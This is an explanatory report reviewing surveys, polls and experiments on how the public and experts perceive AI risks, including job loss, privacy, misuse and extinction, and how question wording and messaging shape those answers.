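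Experts expected more of the scenarios to happen than the public did and thought they would be safer and more useful, but still judged them slightly negative overall. Risk also seemed to matter less to experts. When the researchers compared people rather than scenarios, perceived benefit had about twice the weight of perceived risk in the public's overall judgements (0.70 against 0.36) and about three times the weight in the experts' (0.62 against 0.20). Experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control.

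This doesn't show that the public is wrong, since nobody has a death toll for AI judges or for machines that escape control. The researchers recruited experts through their own contacts and by emailing authors in the field, and 62 of the 119 said they had basic knowledge or were well informed, not that they were experts. People who think AI is useful are also more likely to work in the field.

Brauner and colleagues add that experts' ratings varied more from one scenario to the next, which they interpret as a sign of more nuanced judgement. Some of that variation is probably noise, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario, and an average of 25 answers varies much more by chance than an average of 230.

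### AI in human jobs

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each country to rate, from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at above 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at below 53. Differences between countries were much larger than chance would produce, but national wealth, religiosity and progress in AI did not predict them.

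AI judges ranked first or second in all 20 countries, while AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17. The result for judges fits the German ratings, where "administers justice" was also among the scenarios rated riskiest.

The researchers explain fear of AI as a mismatch between the qualities a job requires and those people think AI could have. Participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good judge, for example, should be, and then how far AI could ever have each quality. If someone wants a judge to score 95 for fairness and thinks AI could reach only 70, AI fails on fairness. Each requirement that AI met was associated with about one point less fear on a 100-point scale. A person who thinks AI meets five of the eight requirements should therefore be only about three points less afraid than one who thinks it meets two.

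The model accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in individuals' fear but 40% of the variation in country averages for each job, so it is more useful for comparing countries than for understanding any one person. It also underestimated fear of AI judges. Dong and colleagues conclude that something outside the model drives much of that fear. Part of it may be a judge's power to send people to prison, which the model's eight qualities don't capture because they describe character.

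Participants also guessed how afraid most people in their country were, and between 51% and 64%, depending on the country, guessed too high. These people, if anything, already believed that others were worried, so a "fire alarm" that showed them this would have less effect on them.

Opinions about medicine are less consistent. The German participants welcomed AI diagnosis but gave AI that decides on treatments a risk score of 46. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, found that medical applications such as assisted surgery seemed the riskiest. But their list came from existing applications that most of a group of Italian students recognised, including one that picks restaurants, and surgery looks more dangerous compared with choosing a restaurant than compared with warfare.

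### Failures that people overlook

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) recruited 960 Americans online in August 2025 and gave each person one of 24 situations involving an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Half the participants read only the situation and said what could go wrong, without a rating scale to suggest what to consider. The others also read about a failure, such as a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely it was.

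People asked to come up with an AI failure mostly described bad output. About 28% of answers described poor or unsatisfactory work and 27% described made-up information. Few mentioned malicious use or developers who collect data improperly, though both are common in published reports of AI incidents.

In Germany, by contrast, criminal misuse got the highest risk score of all. The two surveys differ in many ways, and most of the American situations put the participant in the role of the chatbot's user, which does little to bring crime to mind. Even so, criminal misuse may be another danger with high concern and low salience.

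People who read about a failure tended to rate it as more likely if it involved misuse by users than if it was another kind of failure. Everyone who read about students handing in essays written by Waso rated this very likely, but only one person who read about Waso replying with gibberish did. Each version had only about 20 readers. Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may explain the difference, because press reports also describe misuse by users more often than other kinds of failure.

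### Four groups of risk perceivers

Averages can hide the people an incident would affect most. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for groups among 5,255 Americans whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and finds the patterns that make the actual answers most likely. The answers covered six specific harms, including impersonation, job loss and biased decisions, as well as trust, regulation and general feelings about AI.

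| Group | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about each harm; most want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about each harm; most distrust AI |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about each harm |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed answers; the most excited about AI |

Rafe and colleagues describe these groups as qualitatively different, but three of them differ mainly in how strongly their members answered, and some people pick the strongest option on any questionnaire. Choosing four groups was also partly a judgement call. The fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried, but they chose four partly because a fifth would have contained only 1.5% of the sample.

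People in the Extreme Alarm group were also the most worried about speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on the road, though the differences were small. On a three-point scale, they rated aggressive driving about a quarter of a point more severe than the Moderate Skeptics did. Some of the worry about AI that surveys record may therefore reflect a general tendency to worry, or to give strong answers. Age, gender, politics and other background facts explained very little about who belonged to which group.

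Moderate Skeptics were more sceptical of AI drivers than any other group, including Extreme Alarm. The researchers attribute this to trust, but in their own figures 79% of the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 46% of Moderate Skeptics, so distrust can't explain the difference.

In 2024, nearly three in ten Americans fell into the Extreme Alarm group, meaning they chose the strongest answer for most harms. If an AI incident frightened them further, the same questions would not detect it.

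### Where AI would fall on the map

No published study seems to have been designed to compare AI with nuclear power, pandemics and terrorism on dread risk and unknown risk. Hussain and colleagues came closest by collecting a large set of ratings that included AI, but they did not use it to compare AI with particular dangers. Rafe and colleagues describe AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control, which is plausible, but they did not measure either quality. Dong and colleagues contrast fear of AI with fear of nuclear power, but they did not ask anyone about nuclear power.

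Other researchers have applied the two dimensions to related technologies or written new scales. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) applies them to cloud computing. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) introduces 12 questions on how dangerous a robot seems, covering feelings, physical vulnerability, ominousness and mental readiness. This scale may measure fear of robots very well, but because it was written for robots, researchers cannot use it to test whether people dread them more than nuclear reactors.

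Even a study that used the classic nine questions would have trouble with AI, because the name covers many different things. Biały and colleagues argue that the public has met AI as a series of separate applications rather than as one technology. Someone asked whether people run the risks of "artificial intelligence" voluntarily might think of the chatbot that planned her dinner, or of the software that rejected her job application. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), the chatbot would be a 1 and the software a 7, so a rating of 4 would describe neither.

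A single score for AI would hide differences between scenarios, just as a single score for "radiation" would hide how much more people dread nuclear power than X-rays. The German risk scores run from −23 for AI with a sense of humour to 68 for criminal misuse. It would make more sense to rate voice fraud, AI weapons and AI-designed pathogens as separate hazards, on the same list as nuclear power and terrorism.

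AI is also hard to rate on control. People choose when to use a chatbot, which makes its risks look voluntary and controllable, like those of driving. But they can't opt out of the risks from criminals and armies using AI, and they have no say in what a company builds next. The same German sample gave "helps me with my tasks" a risk score of 2 and "can no longer be controlled by humans" a score of 57. When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI governance should focus on, 45% chose human control and supervision, more than three times as many as chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

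The most dreadful possibilities are also the least studied. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find almost no empirical research on public attitudes to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

### Does everyday use lower fear?

If AI frightens people because it is new, fear should decline as they get used to it, and several findings are consistent with this. In the American chatbot survey, most people who used generative AI had positive opinions of its abilities and impact, while most non-users had negative ones. In Germany, people who felt they understood AI and could use it well tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.18). A meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues, which the German researchers cite, also links familiarity with lower perceived risk.

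Familiarity is only weakly linked to perceived risk. In the German data, readiness to use AI, comfort with technology, age and gender together accounted for only 6% of the variation in perceived risk. Familiarity was more strongly linked to perceived benefit (0.27). In the Italian team's preliminary survey of 291 people from several countries, those who said they knew more about AI thought it more valuable to society (0.23) but not significantly less risky. Knowledge may even increase worry. In a study by Lee and colleagues, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

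None of these surveys shows that using AI changes anyone's mind. People who already dislike AI may refuse to use it, which would make users more positive than non-users even if using AI had no effect on anyone's views. The American sample makes the comparison harder because 93% of participants used AI and only about 60 people did not. A convincing test would randomly assign people to have either regular access to AI or none for several months, and ask both groups about a range of dangers before and after.

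Such a test might well find that people relax about chatbots but still fear AI in courts or warfare, because using a chatbot to write emails teaches them very little about autonomous weapons. Dread may also not fade with familiarity, since people still dreaded nuclear power long after it had become more familiar.

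## What do polls say people fear about AI?

Rating studies help compare one use of AI with another, but most of their data come from 2024 and 2025. By autumn 2026, pollsters had newer figures, mainly from the United States.

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly in the United States. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and 64% held this view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the same survey, adds that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this about protecting workers, but only about half said it about promoting innovation.

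The Quinnipiac University Poll asked at about the same time whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat" concerned). Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they preferred slowing development to stopping it.

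### Which fears come first

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about a wider range of harms. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026, and mostly the same people again in June and July. Respondents said whether AI would have a positive, negative or equally mixed effect on various areas of American life over the next ten years. The table gives ten of the 13 areas in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

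| Area | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect | Asked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | Summer |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | Summer |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | Summer |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% | Summer |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% | Summer |
| Mental health | 48% | 17% | Spring |
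| Competition with China | 43% | 5% | Spring |
| Education | 40% | 29% | Summer |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | Spring |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | Spring |

Using AI doesn't seem to ease people's worry about privacy. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 69% expected it to have a negative effect on privacy, compared with 68% of those who hadn't used it. Frequent users were less likely than non-users to expect a negative effect on education (31% compared with 49%). This may be because people who use a chatbot can see whether it helps with homework but not what the company does with their data.

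British adults gave similar answers. The UK's statistics office, ONS (2026), surveyed 3,510 people in Great Britain between 3 and 28 June, asking how AI could harm their own lives and allowing multiple answers. The most common answers were difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime (63%). Only 7% thought AI could not affect them badly.

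Most of these are concrete harms, and many people have already encountered some version of them in a scam call or a fake video. Annenberg's list did not include human extinction or AI that escapes control, so its results can't be used to compare those fears with worries about privacy. In a Quinnipiac poll that asked which of two broader dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. That fits the German ratings, in which criminal misuse scored highest for risk. But the question allowed only one answer, so someone who chose misuse may be nearly as worried about agents.

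Extinction by AI seems much less pressing to people when they compare it with other possible causes of extinction. In August 2025 YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% picked robots or AI, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. The survey is more than a year old, and warnings about AI agents have become much more prominent since. Because it asked only for the three most likely causes, someone who was worried about AI could still have left it out.

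### Other people's jobs

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Most workers also expect AI to lead to job losses across the country, but they are less worried about losing their own jobs.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. But when Annenberg asked people in the spring about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, only 29% were worried, including 10% who were very worried. Another 30% were not working, so about 41% of those with a job were worried.

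YouGov found a similar pattern in its nine countries. The most common view in every country was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, held by 45% to 66% of respondents. But 67% to 80% of workers said they were not worried about their current job, and no more than 9% in any country were "very worried". People were somewhat more anxious about their future careers. In the four English-speaking countries, 40% to 49% of adults under 30 were worried about theirs.

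People can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still feel safe in their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten over a decade, nearly everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who felt safe. The questions also cover different periods, so a worker may feel secure this year and still expect trouble by 2036. Some of the gap may be wishful thinking. The psychologist Neil Weinstein found in 1980 that students thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer most misfortunes, and many later studies have found the same tendency. The polls can't separate these explanations, because pollsters don't ask people to estimate the probability of losing their own job.

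British polls show how much measured personal fear depends on the question. In the ONS survey, 47% of people aged 16 to 29 and 49% of those aged 30 to 49 thought AI could put their job at risk. Those figures are far higher than the shares of workers who told YouGov they were worried. Opinion may have changed in the ten months between the two surveys, but a simpler explanation is that people can believe something *could* happen to them without worrying about it.

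Fear for oneself seems more likely to produce the bodily alarm that separates fear from concern, but fear for society can still matter politically. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found in 1981 that Americans' votes followed their view of the national economy more closely than the state of their own finances. So a voter with a safe job might vote against a government over mass unemployment. But she would have to see the unemployment first, and in 2026 most people were still only predicting it.

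### Worry and anger

Few pollsters ask what people feel about AI. The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University, is an exception. It surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, half said they were worried about AI, including 48% of daily users. The share who said they were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

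The respondents were people who sign up to answer online surveys, not a random sample of the population. The researchers weighted the answers to match the country on age, education and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for every difference between these volunteers and everyone else. The rise in anger is therefore more trustworthy than the level of anger, if the survey company recruited people in much the same way both times.

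More anger does not necessarily mean more fear. In the experiment after the attacks of 11 September, angry people gave lower estimates of future risk than frightened people did. Angry people also need someone to blame, and for Americans that could be the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders, including 45% who had none. Employers could be another target, since 31% of workers in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI. People who are angry for these reasons might want fines, compensation or a say at work more than a pause in development.

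Telling a pollster "I am worried" is also a weak sign of fear. Pollsters could measure fear more closely by adapting a question Gallup asked about terrorism in 2001, whether people worried that they or a relative would become a victim. They could ask it separately about fraud, job loss, a cyberattack and an engineered disease, and then check whether worried people had changed their behavior.

### Democrats and Republicans

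Democrats are more uneasy about AI than Republicans on most measures. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Annenberg survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs. Among all adults, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about their own job or hours.

On at least one measure, Democrats became less confident in AI than Republicans only recently. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Total confidence hardly changed. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so the answers may partly have reflected whether people trusted whoever was in charge.

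The same explanation could account for why the partisan gap on regulation was much wider in one poll than in another. When the Rutgers team asked whether AI should be strictly regulated, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said it should. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had. People answering Annenberg's question could be judging the current government as well as AI, and only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC survey approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

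Neither party has a clear lead with the public on AI. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 3,554 adults in July which party they agreed with in 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% agreed with neither, 23% with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. The next highest share agreeing with neither was 33%, on the budget deficit. The prospects for lasting legislation are better than they were after the first months of COVID-19, when the parties were far apart on how serious the virus was. But that advantage could disappear quickly if one party adopted the issue.

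Age differences are less consistent. Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024 and above the 39% for all adults. In Britain, the share who saw more risks than benefits did not vary by age, but it was higher among women (42%) than men (34%).

### How the question shapes the answer

It is easy to agree with a pollster that a danger is worrying, and refusing can seem careless, particularly if the danger is human extinction. The phrase "could potentially threaten" also covers very unlikely dangers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly call herself somewhat concerned, because that is a frightening chance of everybody dying. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore includes people with very different beliefs. When The Argument asked voters a few months earlier whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct,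 27% said yes.

The choice of answers matters too. Four surveys from 2026 asked roughly whether AI does more harm or more good.

| Survey | What people judged | More harm | About equal | More good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Their day-to-day lives | 53% | Not an option | 34% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Society in general | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June and July | The United States over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
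| ONS, June | Risks against benefits | 38% | 43% | 13% |

In the three surveys with a middle option, the pessimistic share was almost identical. It was about 14 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll, where people who saw equal harm and good had to choose a side or give no opinion. But the optimistic share was higher there as well, and by more. A question without a middle option therefore seems to make the public look more divided as well as more worried. (Some of the difference may be real, since people could judge AI's effect on daily life differently from its effect on the country.)

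A headline could accurately say "most Americans expect more harm than good" based on Quinnipiac's poll, or "most Americans see equal harm and good" based on Gallup's. Comparisons over time are safer when the pollster keeps the same wording. Gallup's pessimistic share rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%, though it had already been 40% in 2023. The British share rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38%.

Many questions also leave out a policy's drawbacks. AP-NORC asked people to rate each government priority separately, so a respondent could call human control, workers' jobs, the environment and economic growth all very important without choosing between them. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still supported them. But 77% of the same sample wanted development to slow down or stop anyway, so most supporters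 saw the slowdown as a benefit.

Support for regulation looks lower when people have to weigh it against another aim. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% said it should be minimally regulated to promote innovation. Strict regulation still has a large lead, but its support is 27 points below 86%. The two questions also differ in other ways, including how strict the proposed rules sound, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much a competing aim matters. A harder test would pair regulation with a consequence people dislike, such as higher prices or a Chinese lead in military AI.

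### AI among other problems

Pollsters can avoid suggesting a topic by asking open-ended questions. Gallup (2026) uses the standard wording, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September, only 1% gave an answer about advancing technology. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked which one issue people most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about in the midterm elections. Technology or AI was named by 2%, the economy by 27%, and another 27% named no issue.

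Pew also ran an experiment on prompting. It asked half the sample (1,793 people) the open-ended question and the other half (1,761) the same question with a choice of five issues or "other".

| Issue | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| No answer or don't know | 27% | 2% |

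People gave an answer far more often when they had a list, so the share choosing any issue on it could rise. But among people who answered, healthcare still rose from about 5% without the list to 19% with it. Many people evidently care about healthcare without thinking of it first. AI was not on Pew's list, so anyone choosing it had to write it in. All the write-in answers that Pew left in a general "something else" group came to 3%.

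AI does not do much better on a list that names it. In the July survey of voters from Puck (2026), 2% picked artificial intelligence from a list of 16 as the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second. Cost of living was in the top two for 45%. Echelon Insights (2026) used the same question in June and found 1% and 4% for AI. Reminding people of AI is therefore not enough to make it a priority. Questions about concern produce high numbers mainly because respondents don't have to choose between AI and other issues.

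The number of answers people may give matters at least as much. ONS let British adults choose every issue they considered important, and 88% included the cost of living. Only 17% of Americans named it to Gallup. No plausible difference in inflation between the two countries would explain a gap that wide. AI was not among the commonly reported issues that ONS listed.

Election surveys also suggest that few voters consider AI the top issue. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News. Roughly seven in ten chose either the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI, immigration, healthcare and crime. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff from April, found that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered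 most to voters, while 93% expected this of inflation and the cost of living. Staff expectations matter because legislators respond to the public fear they think exists, as they did after Sputnik.

These low figures are imperfect measures of political importance. A question that allows only one answer records just the first thing on somebody's mind, and most issues score low on it. An issue can also have political influence when few voters rank it highly. Abortion and gun rights were each among the top two issues for just 2% of voters in the July survey, half the figure for AI, yet both have well-organised supporters who have decided elections and blocked laws. To gain similar influence, concern about AI may need an equally determined minority more than a larger share of the public.

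The other weakness is that polls can record fear of AI as concern about something else. A graphic designer who has lost clients to image generators might tell Gallup that the country's biggest problem is jobs, and Gallup would count her answer as economic. In Britain, the share of people who told ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. AI may have contributed, but ONS did not ask people why they chose employment, and a weak labour market would have the same effect.

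Local feeling is stronger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Over the same period, the share of adults who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise (42% in the spring and 39% in the summer).

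Opposition to data centres is poor evidence of a growing fear of AI, because residents can object to the noise, water use or electricity bills without having any view about autonomous agents. In the spring, 38% of adults told Annenberg that they expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs. Residents with these local objections may be completely satisfied if the county council refuses a building permit, even if the company builds the same data centre in the next state.

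## Do concrete harms move people more than warnings of catastrophe?

Polls only record what people already think about AI. To test what would change their minds, experimenters can give different people different messages and compare the answers. People who work on AI disagree about the likely result. Some critics of extinction warnings say talk of a speculative disaster draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Some campaigners who fear extinction suspect that warning the public about it persuades hardly anyone to act.

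### Do extinction warnings distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

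Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. Not every experiment included every rating. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read the extinction headlines than among people who read nothing.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
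|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 readers moved up by one point. The warnings therefore had a modest effect on how people saw existential harm. They did not consistently make present harms seem less serious.

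The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, but it is weak. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After the researchers corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Only three figures in the table passed after the correction: the two rises for existential harm and the February rise of 0.18 for present harms. The February rise suggests a warning about extinction can make people slightly more wary of AI in general. A commentary on the study, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, agrees.

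Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes, but the ratings support a narrower claim. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about the same. None of these ratings measured worry, and someone can think extinction is unlikely and still fear it more than biased hiring software.

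The experiments did not test whether warnings of extinction distract newspapers and Senate committees from present harms. A newspaper has one front page, and a committee has time for only so many hearings. If editors and senators devote these to extinction, present harms could get less attention even if no individual reader cares less about them.

### Choosing between messages

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) was designed to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The online survey of 1,063 Americans, run on 20 and 21 October 2025, used 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four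 messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling every message very important, as they can when they rate messages one at a time. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as most compelling minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once.

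| Invented message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 15 | +25 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The abstract says existential risk scored lowest "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

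The scores in the invented table add up to zero, as they always do with this method, because each choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one. Some messages will score above zero and others below it, whether all four would persuade everybody to sign a petition or none would persuade anyone. The real survey can therefore be used to rank the themes, but it can't show whether any of the messages would get people to act.

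An average score can also hide a committed minority. In the invented example, ten people found the extinction message the most compelling of the four. If three of them campaigned for years and the 40 who preferred the jobs message did nothing, the message with the worst score would have had the most political effect. Trippenbach and colleagues' winning theme, jobs, has a related problem. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

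The wording of individual messages mattered too. One mental health message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had left them doubting what was real, did so badly that it pulled the average for its theme down from about zero. For jobs and children, plain statements of the risk did better than emotional stories. This agrees with the older experiments on vividness, in which striking details often failed to make a message more persuasive.

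The researchers also had a stake in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, for a communications agency called Blue State, and for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank last. But a survey the foundation ran in June had already led it to favour campaigns about jobs and relationships, and the team chose all 18 messages in the October test.

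### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings run into three psychological barriers. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, but this doesn't seem to fit all the evidence. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and worldview, which can include dismissing the message. If people were simply turning away from death, messages about child suicide and weapons of mass destruction should have done poorly too. But Trippenbach and colleagues think stories about child suicide are unusually good at engaging the public, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality.

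Research on other frightening messages gives the theory little support. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples, and in 89 of them the message explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death will weaken a message that asks people to give up a source of self-esteem, such as a suntan. The results leaned that way but were much too uncertain to count as support, partly because only six samples had such a message without a mention of death.

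The second proposed barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's ability doubled every year, it would be 32 times as great after five years. Someone who saw it double in the first year and expected the same amount to be added each year would predict only a sixfold increase. Experiments since the 1970s have found that this error is very common, even among educated people who know about it. It could well make a forecast of runaway AI sound absurd. But messages about jobs scored highest, even though forecasts of mass unemployment depend on the same rapid progress and so should sound absurd too.

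The third explanation is that people engage more easily with information they can connect to themselves. It fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the other two do, although the research behind it is mostly about memory. It doesn't explain why people without children ranked messages about children second. It also fits poorly with the "World Guardians", a group that Trippenbach and colleagues identified in the foundation's June survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries and consider one of the easiest to mobilise. World Guardians vote, sign petitions and worry about what AI will mean for future generations, but they think their own jobs are relatively safe.

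A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause extinction. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought extinction less likely than present harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys with similar results. People who find a danger implausible have little reason to choose a message about it, however they feel about death. If this is the main reason, opinions could change quickly once something made the danger look real.

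### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and executives signed it. The peak was small, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more, with peaks in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, each after news coverage of a death linked to a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the August 2025 peak, then rose too.

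This evidence that concrete harms engage people more is weaker than it looks, because the cases differ in the kind of news as well as the kind of harm. The peaks for suicide followed deaths, and the peak for extinction followed a statement. It would be fairer to compare the statement with an open letter from psychologists warning that chatbots could lead teenagers to kill themselves, and the deaths with an incident in which an AI system nearly caused a catastrophe.

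The link to regulation is also uncertain. Coverage of the deaths in 2023 and 2024 did not noticeably increase searches for regulation, so the pattern rests on a single month. "Near zero" is a relative measure, because Google scales each chart to its highest point, and one tall peak makes everything else look flat. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative, since searches are volatile and may not lead to lasting political activity.

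### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture of what extinction warnings can do. It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

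About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%.

That change overstates how persuasive the event was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and six gave a lower one. The answer ranges are so wide that the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move to the next range.

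The event had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

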